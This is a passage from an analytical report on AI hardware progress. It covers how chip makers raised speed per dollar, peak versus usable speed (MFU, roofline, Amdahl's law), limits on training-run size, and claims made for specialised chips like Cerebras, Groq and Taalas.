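| Second die in the package | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | about 5,000 |

**Shorter number formats** helped most. To multiply two numbers, a chip combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the bits cuts the work by about three-quarters. Nvidia went from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4. It can't halve the bits many more times, since a 2-bit number has only four possible values. Dally suggests improving the 4-bit formats instead, for example by giving each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale. This makes the arithmetic more accurate, so more of a model can run in 4 bits.

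Chips also have almost no efficiency left to gain from doing more work per instruction. Fetching an instruction and its numbers once took about 30 picojoules, while the multiplication and addition took 1.5, an overhead of 2,000%. Tensor cores do 128 or more operations per instruction, which has cut the overhead to about 11% in current GPUs. Removing the rest would save only about a tenth of the energy.

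Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips have supported it since the A100, and it doubles their peak speed if the developer sets two of every four parameters to zero. A model that doesn't work well with that many zeros can't use the speedup. Dally hopes for patterns with even more zeros, but models would then have to work with fewer nonzero parameters.

Smaller transistors are the most dependable source of repeated gains, but a threefold gain over twelve years is only about 10% a year. Chip makers can also put more silicon in each package. Blackwell counts as one GPU but contains two dies (separate pieces of silicon), each about as large as the factory's equipment can print. Packages can grow further. Epoch AI reports that TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, plans packages 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026 and 14 times in 2028. But the buyer pays for the extra silicon,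 so it adds far more to speed per chip than to speed per dollar.

Newer chips use more power, which neither breakdown lists. Dally's 2022 slides put the A100 at 400 watts, and the 2023 slides put the H100 at 700. Cooling and electricity supplies limit how far makers can keep raising power.

Without the shorter formats, sparsity and the second die, Nvidia's 5,000-fold gain shrinks to about 39-fold, or 36% a year, and most of that came from tensor cores. Merritt reports in *Heeding Huang's Law* that Dally is still confident the rapid gains will continue through simpler number formats, more sparsity and better memory circuits. Dally has a long record of finding such gains, but the two largest sources in his table are close to their limits. A forecaster could reasonably use 49% for the next chip generation and should expect a lower rate after that.

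### Mainstream chips in late 2026

The table gives peak dense speeds (without sparsity) in petaflop/s. The figures come from the makers' specifications, except that AMD's 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth come from StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*, and Huawei's figures come from Epoch AI. The 8-bit speeds for Google and AMD follow from ratios the companies give.

| Chip | 4-bit | 8-bit | Memory bandwidth, terabytes/s | Status |
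|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 | 17.5 | 19.2 | shipping |
| AMD MI455X | 40.3 | 20.1 | 23.3 | mass production due in spring 2027 |
| Google TPU 8t | 12.6 | 6.3 | 6.5 | announced |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.9 | in use since December 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2 | 1 | 4 | due at the end of 2026 |

When Nvidia launched Rubin, Blackwell's successor, it advertised 5 times the GB200's inference speed and 3.5 times its training speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Both multiples use the GB200's dense 4-bit speed, 10 petaflop/s, as the baseline. But a footnote in Nvidia's specifications marks Rubin's inference speed, 50 petaflop/s, as sparse, so only the training multiple compares two dense speeds.

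In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin reaches 4 petaflop/s, 1.6 times Blackwell's speed. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, and Blackwell has 208 billion, which is also a ratio of 1.6. Rubin's larger gains in the shorter formats probably come from devoting more of the chip to them. An engineer's analysis, *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), includes a guess that most software will run 1.5 to 2 times as fast on a Rubin rack as on a GB300 rack without special tuning.

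Halving the 8-bit speed gave a fair estimate of the 16-bit speed for Colossus 2, but for Rubin that estimate would be more than twice the true figure. A Rubin chip is nearly nine times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision but only four times as fast at 16-bit.

Whether Rubin beats the trend depends on its price and the precision a developer uses. It arrives about 18 months after the first GB300 sales, and on trend, speed per dollar should grow 1.8-fold in that time. Rubin's 4-bit speed is 2.6 times that of the B300, which Epoch AI lists at 13.5 petaflop/s and about $40,000. For 4-bit work, Rubin would therefore match the trend at about $57,000 and beat it at any lower price. For a developer who trains only in 16 bits, it falls short of the trend even at the B300's price.

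AMD advertises a "10X performance increase" for the MI455X over the MI355X, but the available figures suggest a gain of at most about fourfold. Converge Digest's *AMD lays out full stack vision for AI infrastructure* lists the MI355X at 20 petaflop/s in 4-bit and 5 in 16-bit, which would make the MI455X only twice as fast in 4-bit. AMD's comparison with Rubin implies that the MI455X reaches about 5 petaflop/s in 16-bit, which would be no gain, so the MI355X figures probably assume sparsity. If so, the dense gains are about fourfold in 4-bit and twofold in 16-bit. AMD's racks are also later than Nvidia's. The Next Web reports engineering samples in the second half of 2026 and mass production from the second quarter of 2027.

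Google's eighth-generation TPU pod, a large group of linked chips, has "nearly 3x" the computing performance of the previous generation, according to Vahdat in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. The new pod has 9,600 chips and reaches 121 exaflop/s. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists the previous generation, Ironwood, at 9,216 chips and 42.5 exaflop/s. The new pod is 2.85 times as fast with 4% more chips, or 2.7 times as fast per chip. But Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, explain that the new chip's 4-bit mode doubles the speed of its matrix unit, so each chip is only about 1.37 times as fast in the same number format.

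Google also claims up to 2.7 times the training performance per dollar, which is what developers would get if they used 4-bit numbers throughout and paid the same price per chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, the TPU 8t has 11.5% less memory bandwidth than Ironwood, apparently to save money. Bandwidth matters less for training than for generating text, for which Google sells a separate chip, the TPU 8i, with 8.6 terabytes per second.

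Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the H100's 8-bit speed, four years after the H100 began shipping. Huawei plans to double chip speed with each of the next two generations, reaching four times the 950's speed by late 2028. Epoch AI expects smaller transistors to increase speed by only about 20%, so the remaining factor of 3.3 would have to come mostly from larger dies and more of them. The gap with Nvidia is narrower per dollar. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar but the same memory bandwidth.

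### Taking apart Amazon's 4.4 times

Amazon claims up to 4.4 times the computing performance for its Trainium3 servers, as NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* reports. The comparison is between whole servers. In AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025), a full server links 144 chips of 2.52 petaflop/s each, for a total of 362. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* describes each chip as twice as fast as its predecessor. The rest of the multiple comes from putting more chips in each server:

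4.4 per server = 2 per chip × 2.2 times as many chips

The server's buyer pays for the additional chips, so they don't increase speed per dollar. They can still be useful because a large model runs better when more chips share the fastest links. NAND Research reports that Amazon claims three times the throughput per chip on one of OpenAI's open models, which is more than the peak speeds alone would give.

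Whether Trainium3's twofold gain over Trainium2 is unusual depends on the starting date. Epoch AI's sales data include a few Trainium2 chips from early 2024, almost two years before Trainium3. The trend would give a factor of about 2.1 over that period, so a doubling would be ordinary. But Amazon made Trainium2 generally available only in December 2024, a year before Trainium3, and a doubling in one year is a third better than the trend. Both calculations assume that Trainium3 costs Amazon no more than Trainium2.

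Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, looks more impressive. Amazon originally aimed for 6 times Trainium3's speed in 4-bit arithmetic and 3 times in 8-bit. EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026) reports a new target of 10 times the computing performance, with 5 times the memory bandwidth. If the 10 refers to 4-bit arithmetic and the 4-bit gain is still twice the 8-bit gain, 8-bit speed would rise 5-fold, compared with about 2-fold from two years of the usual trend. Trainium4 could then cost 2.5 times as much as Trainium3 and still match the trend in performance per dollar.

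A chip's targets can rise or fall before it ships. The target for Rubin's memory bandwidth has fallen from 22 terabytes per second in January 2026 to 19.2. Amazon's target rose, which 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) attributes to AI agents that ran hundreds of power-saving experiments and improved the energy efficiency of one important training circuit by 30%, in under a week instead of several months. Such work could offset part of the expected slowdown, but a 30% improvement in one circuit is a much smaller gain for the whole chip.

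## Working out how much of the speed is usable

Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year measures growth in peak speed per dollar, but developers always train models below peak speed, sometimes far below it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training Beam, a language model, on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in 21.9 days. Averaged over the whole run, each chip did about 0.31 petaflop/s of useful work, or about 2% of its peak of about 13.5 petaflop/s in 4-bit arithmetic.

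Most of this 43-fold gap comes from the number format and idle arithmetic units. The company trained mostly in 16-bit arithmetic, where the chip's peak is one sixth as high. Even when the run went smoothly, the chips reached only 21% of the 16-bit peak, a further factor of 4.8. Crashes and slow restarts account for the remaining factor of 1.5. A forecaster can look up the effect of the number format in a datasheet but has to estimate the rest.

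### Calculating utilisation

Engineers measure utilisation as useful arithmetic divided by peak, and call it model FLOP utilisation, or MFU:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s

Training takes six operations per parameter per token. About two run the model forwards, and about four work out how to adjust it. Inference only runs the model forwards, so it takes about two.

Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 6,144 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 2,250 teraflop/s, could have done 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 21.9 days, so the run achieved 13% of peak. Reflection AI reports an average model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 18%, including slow periods after restarts, and says 77% of the run's duration went on steps that contributed to the final model. Multiplying those gives 14%, which agrees well with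 the first estimate.

MFU differs from the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software displays. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that when a chip is mostly waiting for data, the displayed figure can stay high while MFU drops.

MFU also depends on which peak speed is used to calculate it. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the speed of 4-bit training by the 16-bit peak, which makes different formats easy to compare. But a GB200's 4-bit peak is four times its 16-bit peak, so an MFU calculated this way could exceed 100%. Every row of the table uses a 16-bit peak, which is 2,250 teraflop/s for the first three rows and 2,500 teraflop/s for Nvidia's.

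| Source | Model and chip | Useful teraflop/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI, whole run | Beam, GB300 | 310 | 14% |
| Reflection AI, running smoothly | Beam, GB300 | 470 | 21% |
| Tao and colleagues, best rate | 1.2 trillion parameters, B300 | 858 | 38% |
| Nvidia, benchmark | DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | 1,048 | 42% |
| Nvidia, benchmark | DeepSeek-V3, GB300 | 1,233 | 49% |

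The third row comes from *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), whose runs used up to 512 chips and did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits. Its 38% would be 19% if measured against the chip's 8-bit peak. The last two rows come from Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). Nvidia has a strong incentive to tune its software to its own chips, so these figures are a better guide to what a very good team can reach than to what a typical run achieves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to aim for an MFU above 40%. Beam's full run reached half that or less, which suggests that forecasters who assume 40% for a new cluster will often be too optimistic.

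All the models in the table are mixtures of experts, which partly explains the low figures. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. The chips still have to store and update the rest, and pass tokens between experts on different chips. In early tests by Tao and colleagues, adding experts slowed training even though the useful work per token hardly changed.

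A low MFU is therefore not always a mistake, since a developer may accept one so that the model learns more from each operation. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares two designs in real training runs. The first made better use of each operation, but the second had a higher MFU and got about 1.2 times as much computation from the same hardware. By the later part of the run, the second design was ahead for the same hardware time.

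### The roofline calculation

Memory is often what keeps utilisation low, and a short calculation shows when. Dividing a chip's peak FLOP/s by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must do on each byte it reads to stay fully busy. For an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic:

2 × 10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 3.35 × 10^12 bytes/s ≈ 597 operations per byte

If a job does fewer operations per byte than this, memory sets the limit:

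highest possible speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

On a graph, this limit rises in a straight line and then goes flat, like the edge of a roof, so engineers call the method roofline analysis.

Suppose the H100 is generating text for one user with a model stored in 8 bits. Each parameter is one byte, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition per token. That is 2 operations per byte, so the chip can reach at most 6.7 teraflop/s, or 0.3% of its peak. Storing the model in 16 bits gives the same percentage, because the peak and the operations per byte both halve.

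Each extra request that the chip handles at the same time adds another 2 operations per byte.

| Requests handled together | Operations per byte | Speed limit, teraflop/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.7 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 64 | 214 | 11% |
| 100 | 200 | 670 | 34% |
| 300 | 600 | 2,000 | 100% |

Real services seldom get near the bottom row, because each conversation also needs its own memory to store intermediate results for every earlier token, which the chip reads again for each new one. If a 70-billion-parameter model fills 70 of an H100's 80 gigabytes and each conversation needs half a gigabyte, only 20 conversations fit. To generate one token for each conversation, the chip reads all 80 gigabytes, which takes 24 milliseconds, and does 2.8 × 10^12 operations, or 5.9% of what it could do in that time at peak speed.

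Measurements on an H100 fall in the same range. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports that one audio model produced 53 tokens per second, with a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 0.096%, when it handled requests one after another. Better software that handled many requests together raised the speed 108-fold on the same hardware, to 5,695 tokens per second with an MFU of 9.95%.

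The roofline is only an upper limit, and a larger chip needs a larger job to get close to it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compares an H100 with Nvidia's cheaper L40S on a job with 32 requests and 32-bit arithmetic. The H100 has more than twice the memory bandwidth, and the roofline predicts it will be faster, but the L40S was faster on most of the model's layers because the matrices were too small to occupy all of the H100's processors. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), the H100 used a smaller share of its peak bandwidth than any other GPU tested when generating for a single user.

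Unlike writing an answer, reading a prompt lets the chip process all the tokens together, so arithmetic usually limits the speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how some services now use separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing answers. Another technique has a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them all in one pass, so the chip does more arithmetic each time it reads the large model's parameters.

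Memory bandwidth increasingly affects training as well. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Reflection AI ran this stage on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks. It used 3.9 to 5.4 chips to generate attempts for every chip that updated the model, so about four-fifths of the hardware was doing inference.

### Why arithmetic has outgrown memory

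Nvidia's H100 servers do 16-bit arithmetic 7.9 times as fast as its V100 servers, but their memory is only 3.7 times as fast, according to the specifications in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). This is partly because arithmetic units fill the area of a chip, while most connections to memory run along its edges. Doubling a chip's length and width therefore gives four times the room for arithmetic but only twice the room for connections. Smaller transistors also make arithmetic more efficient, but they do little to shorten the distance data has to travel from a separate memory chip.

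Shorter number formats widen the gap because they reduce the work of a multiplication more than they reduce the data. The last column below shows how many requests a chip must handle at once before arithmetic limits its speed, ignoring the memory that conversations need.

| Chip and format | Peak, petaflop/s | Memory, terabytes/s | Operations per byte | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 2 | 3.35 | 597 | 299 |
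| GB200, 4-bit | 10 | 8 | 1,250 | 313 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35 | 19.2 | 1,823 | 456 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 | 19.2 | 208 | 208 |

The figures for the GB200 come from *LatentMoE* (2026). Rubin has 5.7 times the H100's memory bandwidth and 4 times its 16-bit speed, so memory bandwidth has recently been catching up with arithmetic speed for 16-bit work. It is still falling behind for 8-bit and 4-bit work. If the model's format stays the same, Rubin should generate text for a few users at a time up to 5.7 times as fast as an H100, regardless of the gain in arithmetic speed.

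### Amdahl's law

Many jobs alternate between arithmetic and other work, such as moving data. If a new chip speeds up only part of the job, the rest soon dominates. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the rule in 1967. If a fraction f of the time goes on the part that improves, and that part becomes s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Suppose a job spends half its time on arithmetic, and a new chip does arithmetic ten times as fast. The job then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the old time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would only double the speed, because the other half of the job would take as long as before.

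Half is a realistic estimate of the share of running time that matrix multiplications take. Nvidia found that they took about 70% for Llama 3 405B, a "dense" model that uses every parameter for every token, but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Making only the multiplications ten times as fast would make the dense model 2.7 times as fast and DeepSeek-V3 at most about 1.8 times as fast.

Utilisation also falls. If the old chip ran at 40% of its peak speed, and the new one has ten times the peak but finishes the job only 1.8 times as fast, the new chip runs at about 7% of its peak. A forecaster who multiplies the new chip's peak by the old chip's utilisation would overestimate its usable speed more than fivefold. Engineers rewrite the software for each new chip and recover some of the lost utilisation, so the first results on a new chip are often its worst.

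The formula assumes that the two kinds of work take turns, but engineers try to run them at the same time. Reflection AI found that one small program was occupying processors that the network software needed. Replacing it cut the time per training step by 10%. However, Tao and colleagues found that overlap sometimes slowed the overlapping programs by more time than it saved.

### Networks, crashes and batch sizes

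Large runs lose further time because thousands of chips have to work together. Each chip in Beam's racks could send data at 900 gigabytes per second to chips in the same rack but at only 50 to chips in other racks, so it matters a lot which chips do which work. Nvidia estimates that exchanging tokens between experts can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time if nobody optimises it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that assigning servers at random on a 512-GPU cluster can make a job two to three times slower.

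Crashes become more common as clusters grow. Beam's training recovered 103 times, or about once every five hours. Reflection AI reports that after a crash, it took a median of 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step and another 34 minutes for the chips to return to 90% of normal speed. In 19 cases the run crashed again before it had fully recovered. Much of this loss was avoidable, since better fault detection and other fixes raised the share of productive time from 73% to 92% for the last 3.4 days.

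If crashes rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would crash every 19 minutes, which is less time than Beam usually needed to get back to speed. Some crashes come from software bugs and don't increase with the number of chips, but very large runs need to keep going when a few chips fail instead of restarting everything.

The batch size sets a subtler limit. At each step, the training algorithm averages its adjustment over a batch of text. A larger batch gives more chips something to do, but at some point the average is already accurate and extra text hardly improves it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this approximation:

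progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, a training step makes half the maximum progress. Doubling the batch size from there doubles the arithmetic per step but increases progress by only a third, to two-thirds of the maximum.

The critical batch size grows during training and with better models, but probably slowly. In the main version of the paper's model, a run with 100 times the compute can use a batch only about twice as large. To finish in the same time, the run still needs 100 times as many chips, so each chip gets smaller pieces of work and spends more of its time communicating.

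### How large a training run can get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation that searches for the fastest way to divide a three-month training run among chips. They looked for the run size at which utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

| Hardware and assumptions, dense models | Utilisation falls above |
|---|---|
| A100 servers | 3 × 10^28 FLOP |
| H100 servers | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
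| H100s, all joined by links as fast as those inside a server | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| The same, with all delays cut tenfold | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |
| H100 servers, if batch sizes can grow much faster | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |

The H100's limit is slightly lower than the A100's because its arithmetic is about three times as fast, but its network is only twice as fast. A faster chip can therefore reach the communication limit sooner.

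A training run of more than about 2 × 10^31 FLOP can't be finished in three months with any number of chips, because some of the work has to happen in sequence. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 consecutive matrix multiplications per step, and each takes at least about 9 microseconds, including network delay. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which allows at most 2.2 billion steps in three months. With 4 million tokens per step and the standard 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model that can be trained in that time has about 430 trillion parameters, and training it takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

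These limits are uncertain by a factor of ten or more because they depend on the square of the batch size. The simulation is also optimistic because it ignores chip failures. But it assumes that fast links connect chips in groups of 8, while current Nvidia racks connect 72. Real hardware therefore falls between the second and third rows of the table, and the first problems probably now appear above 2 × 10^28.

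Estimates for a frontier run in late 2026 ranged from 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP. With training compute growing fivefold a year, runs would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP between early 2028 and early 2029, and the absolute limit in the early 2030s. Runs may become too expensive long before they reach that limit. At 2024 rental prices, 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars.

The size of training runs can't explain most of today's low utilisation, because Beam reached only 21% with a run about 6,000 times smaller than the H100 limit.

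### Dettmers and Fu

In December 2025 two researchers drew opposite conclusions from these constraints. Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, known for methods of storing models in fewer bits, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018. In this view, later gains came from features that chip makers can add only once, such as tensor cores, faster memory, and 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Makers could easily add far more arithmetic units to a chip, but memory could not supply them with data fast enough. Each further improvement in AI needs exponentially more computing, and better chips used to offset much of the cost. Without that help, Dettmers expected scaling to continue for "maybe one, maybe two more years".

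Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, replied within a week. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argued that better software could still get much more out of the hardware, because leading training runs often use only about 20% of its peak speed and inference often uses less than 10%. Fu added that existing models were trained on old hardware and did not yet reflect the newest clusters. Together AI, where Fu is a vice-president, sells GPU computing and benefits if customers believe these claims.

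Taken literally, Dettmers's claim about 2018 is wrong, because speed per dollar has grown quickly since 2023. His account of where the gains came from is stronger, since shorter formats and tensor cores produced most of them. Rubin also fits his argument, since its 16-bit speed rose only in line with its transistor count. But its memory bandwidth is 2.4 times the GB200's, and one-off features have kept arriving for longer than his essay implies.

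The one-year deadline has passed, and scaling has not stopped. The largest data centres kept growing in 2026, and METR's measurements showed capabilities improving rapidly. Companies achieved this largely by buying more chips, which is consistent with Dettmers's warning about cost. The two-year deadline is December 2027, and the evidence so far gives little reason to expect scaling to stop by then.

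Fu's 20% figure has held up well, and Reflection AI's 21% independently supports it. It looks realistic for developers to double useful speed by recovering some of the other 80%. Tao and colleagues, whose work comes from Dettmers's institute, got 1.8 times Beam's useful speed per chip, and Nvidia got 2.6 times, though these are benchmark results for different models.

Together AI goes further in its summary and promises "the next order of magnitude in performance". Ten times Beam's speed would be 4.7 petaflop/s per chip, about twice the 16-bit peak. To reach that, a developer would have to train almost entirely in 4 bits and achieve 35% of the 4-bit peak, although some layers need higher precision. Better utilisation is also a one-off gain, much like the chip features on Dettmers's list. Raising it from 20% to 40% doubles the usable speed once, and it can't exceed 100%.

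Fu's point about the delay between chips and models is the most useful part of the exchange for forecasters. It also came up when the two debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026). In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Nesov estimates that Nvidia's GB200 racks came out in 2024 but that companies built gigawatt-scale systems with them only in 2026. Rubin Ultra is due in 2027, and Nesov expects large enough systems to arrive in late 2028 or 2029. Training then takes months more. Even if chips had stopped improving on the day Dettmers published, models would have kept benefiting for at least another two years from hardware already on sale.

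## Judging claims for specialised and experimental chips

Mainstream chips get about 50% faster per dollar each year, but makers of specialised chips advertise gains of 73, 100 and even 10,000 times. Even an accurate figure may matter little for AI progress, because it may apply only to a single user, to one part of a model or to a chip that exists only in simulation. Each design also addresses a particular bottleneck that doesn't slow every AI workload.

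| Design | Limit it attacks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix processors (Google's TPU) | Fetching data and instructions | In large-scale use |
| Wafer-scale chips (Cerebras) | Memory bandwidth | On sale |
| Chips with only on-chip memory (Groq) | Memory bandwidth, uneven delays | In use |
| Chips with a built-in model (Taalas) | Reading the parameters at all | Demonstrator |
| Photonic | Energy of arithmetic | Prototypes and first trials |
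| Analog in-memory | Moving the parameters | Laboratory, for language models |
| Superconducting | Energy of switching | Laboratory |
| Reversible | Heat from erasing bits | Laboratory |
| Thermodynamic | Energy of random sampling | Small prototypes; larger chip due in 2027 |

### Matrix processors

The main part of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours every clock cycle, so the chip can fetch a number once and use it in many multiplications. The grid in the TPU v2 of 2017 had 128 rows and 128 columns, enough for 32,768 operations per cycle. Nvidia's tensor cores apply a similar idea to smaller blocks, so TPUs no longer have a huge advantage over GPUs.

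Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) report in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* that Google's TPU supercomputers became 3,600 times as fast in eight years. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers accounts for a factor of 2, and linking 9,216 chips instead of 256 accounts for a factor of 36. The rest comes from the chips themselves, each of which became about 50 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. That is an improvement of 63% a year, slightly less than the 70% a year between Nvidia's P100 and GB300.

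Tests on real jobs show smaller and less consistent differences. *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026) compares TPUs with Nvidia GPUs of similar rental cost. The TPUs trained the model 1.61 times as fast, at less than half the cost. On prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, however, the GPUs had 6% higher throughput. At 4,096 tokens the TPUs had 66% higher throughput and produced the first token 23.6 times sooner. Quoted alone, the 23.6 figure would be accurate but could be mistaken for a measure of overall speed.

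The network can distort a comparison even more. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) found that Google's TPU v6e was 3 times as fast as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, on one training job and 39.9 times as fast on another. The paper attributes this to the A100s spending more of their time communicating. Much of the larger gap therefore reflects how one computing centre connected its GPUs.

The main drawback of a TPU is that it is less convenient than a GPU. More software libraries support GPUs, and a developer trying an unusual method will probably get it working sooner on a GPU.

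### Chips that keep the model in fast memory

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a GPU can generate text for one user. Cerebras and Groq increase bandwidth by keeping the model in SRAM, which is memory built on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. SRAM is much faster than a GPU's separate memory chips but takes up far more area per bit.

Cerebras makes one chip from almost an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. Its WSE-3 has 57 times the area of an H100 and holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports that it can read that memory at 21 petabytes per second, about 6,300 times the H100's bandwidth.

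The speeds below, which Ali and colleagues collected from public sources, show how much of this advantage reaches the user.

| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Cerebras CS-3 | 2,100 | maker |
| Llama 4 Scout | Cerebras CS-3 | over 2,600 | independent |
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion parameters | Cerebras CS-3 | about 1,000 | independent |
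| GPT-OSS-120B | Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 | maker |
| Llama 3 70B | Groq, first generation | 284 | independent |
| Llama 3.1 70B | SambaNova SN40L | 461 | maker |
| About 70 billion parameters | GPU services | 30 to 200 | independent |

On models of about 70 billion parameters, Cerebras is therefore 10 to 70 times as fast as a GPU service, far less than 6,300 times. At 16 bits per parameter, such a model takes up 140 gigabytes, which requires four wafers. Reading the whole model from memory takes under 7 microseconds, which would allow 150,000 tokens per second if nothing else took time. At 2,100 tokens per second, each token takes about 476 microseconds, most of which is probably spent passing results between layers and between wafers. Advertised bandwidth can overstate useful speed as much as advertised FLOP/s can.

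Even the 10-to-70-fold gap isn't purely a difference between chips because, as Ali and colleagues point out, the operator of a GPU service decides how many users share a chip. With fewer users, each gets faster answers, but each token costs more. A fair comparison would hold the cost per token constant, which published comparisons rarely do. The Cerebras speeds look sound. In *Cerebras Inference* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison reports getting 1,833 tokens per second from the company's public demonstration of a smaller model, against an advertised 1,800.

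The wafer's main weakness is memory capacity. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 12 wafers even at 4 bits per parameter. Each machine also draws 23 to 25 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, and a fault can stop the whole wafer. Despite these limits, OpenAI has agreed to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras inference capacity. The CS-4, announced in August 2026, doubles the speed of each wafer through better power delivery and cooling, using the same generation of transistors.

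Groq spreads a model over many small chips. Its software plans every operation in advance, so a program takes the same number of clock cycles each time and no unit waits unexpectedly for data. The first chip held 230 megabytes, so an 8-bit model with 70 billion parameters needed about 300 chips. The third generation holds 500 megabytes, so the same model needs 140. An older SemiAnalysis comparison found that Groq spent less on silicon per token than an Nvidia system tuned for short delays, but it left out many other system costs.

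SambaNova, another maker of inference chips, combines a little SRAM with two larger, slower kinds of memory. It gives up some speed so that one machine can hold several large models at once.

Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's design and now sells the chips for use alongside its GPUs. The GPUs process the prompt, and the Groq chips generate the answer. Amazon pairs its Trainium3 chips with Cerebras machines in the same way. These pairings suggest that fast-memory chips will supplement GPUs more than replace them.

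### A chip that can run only one model

Taalas, a Canadian company, builds a model's parameters into the chip's circuits, so its HC1 chip doesn't need to read them from memory. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that the HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, at nearly 17,000 tokens per second. Taalas says this is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, at a tenth of the power.

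Dividing 17,000 by 73 gives 233 tokens per second for the H200. The chip should reach about that speed when serving a single user with 16-bit parameters, since its memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second allows at most 300 tokens per second. With roughly 73 users at once, the H200's total output would approach the HC1's. The HC1 would still answer each user far sooner and, if the power figure is right, use a tenth of the energy. But a company that wants to serve many users cheaply shouldn't expect a 73-fold gain.

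The two chips also use different number formats. Willison (2026) notes in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that the HC1 stores its parameters in a mixture of 3 and 6 bits. This probably reduces accuracy.

Each new model requires a new Taalas chip. Taalas says it can finish a design in about two months because only two of the chip's 100 or more layers change, but a factory then has to make the chip. Customers can adjust a built-in model with adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters. The next chip, HC2, is for models of about 20 billion parameters, so a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek-R1 would need more than 30 chips. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives a figure of 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1, but this comes from a simulation.

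Taalas's HC1 is a technology demonstrator, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas and plans to use its chips alongside GPUs. The Taalas chips would suit a small model that a company intends to run unchanged for a year or more, such as one for speech recognition, but frontier models change too quickly for them.

### Computing with light or electric current

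Photonic chips multiply by letting part of a light beam through and add by combining beams at a detector. The light loses little energy, but the chip has to convert numbers from electricity to light and back. Optical parts are also much larger than transistors, and light is hard to store.

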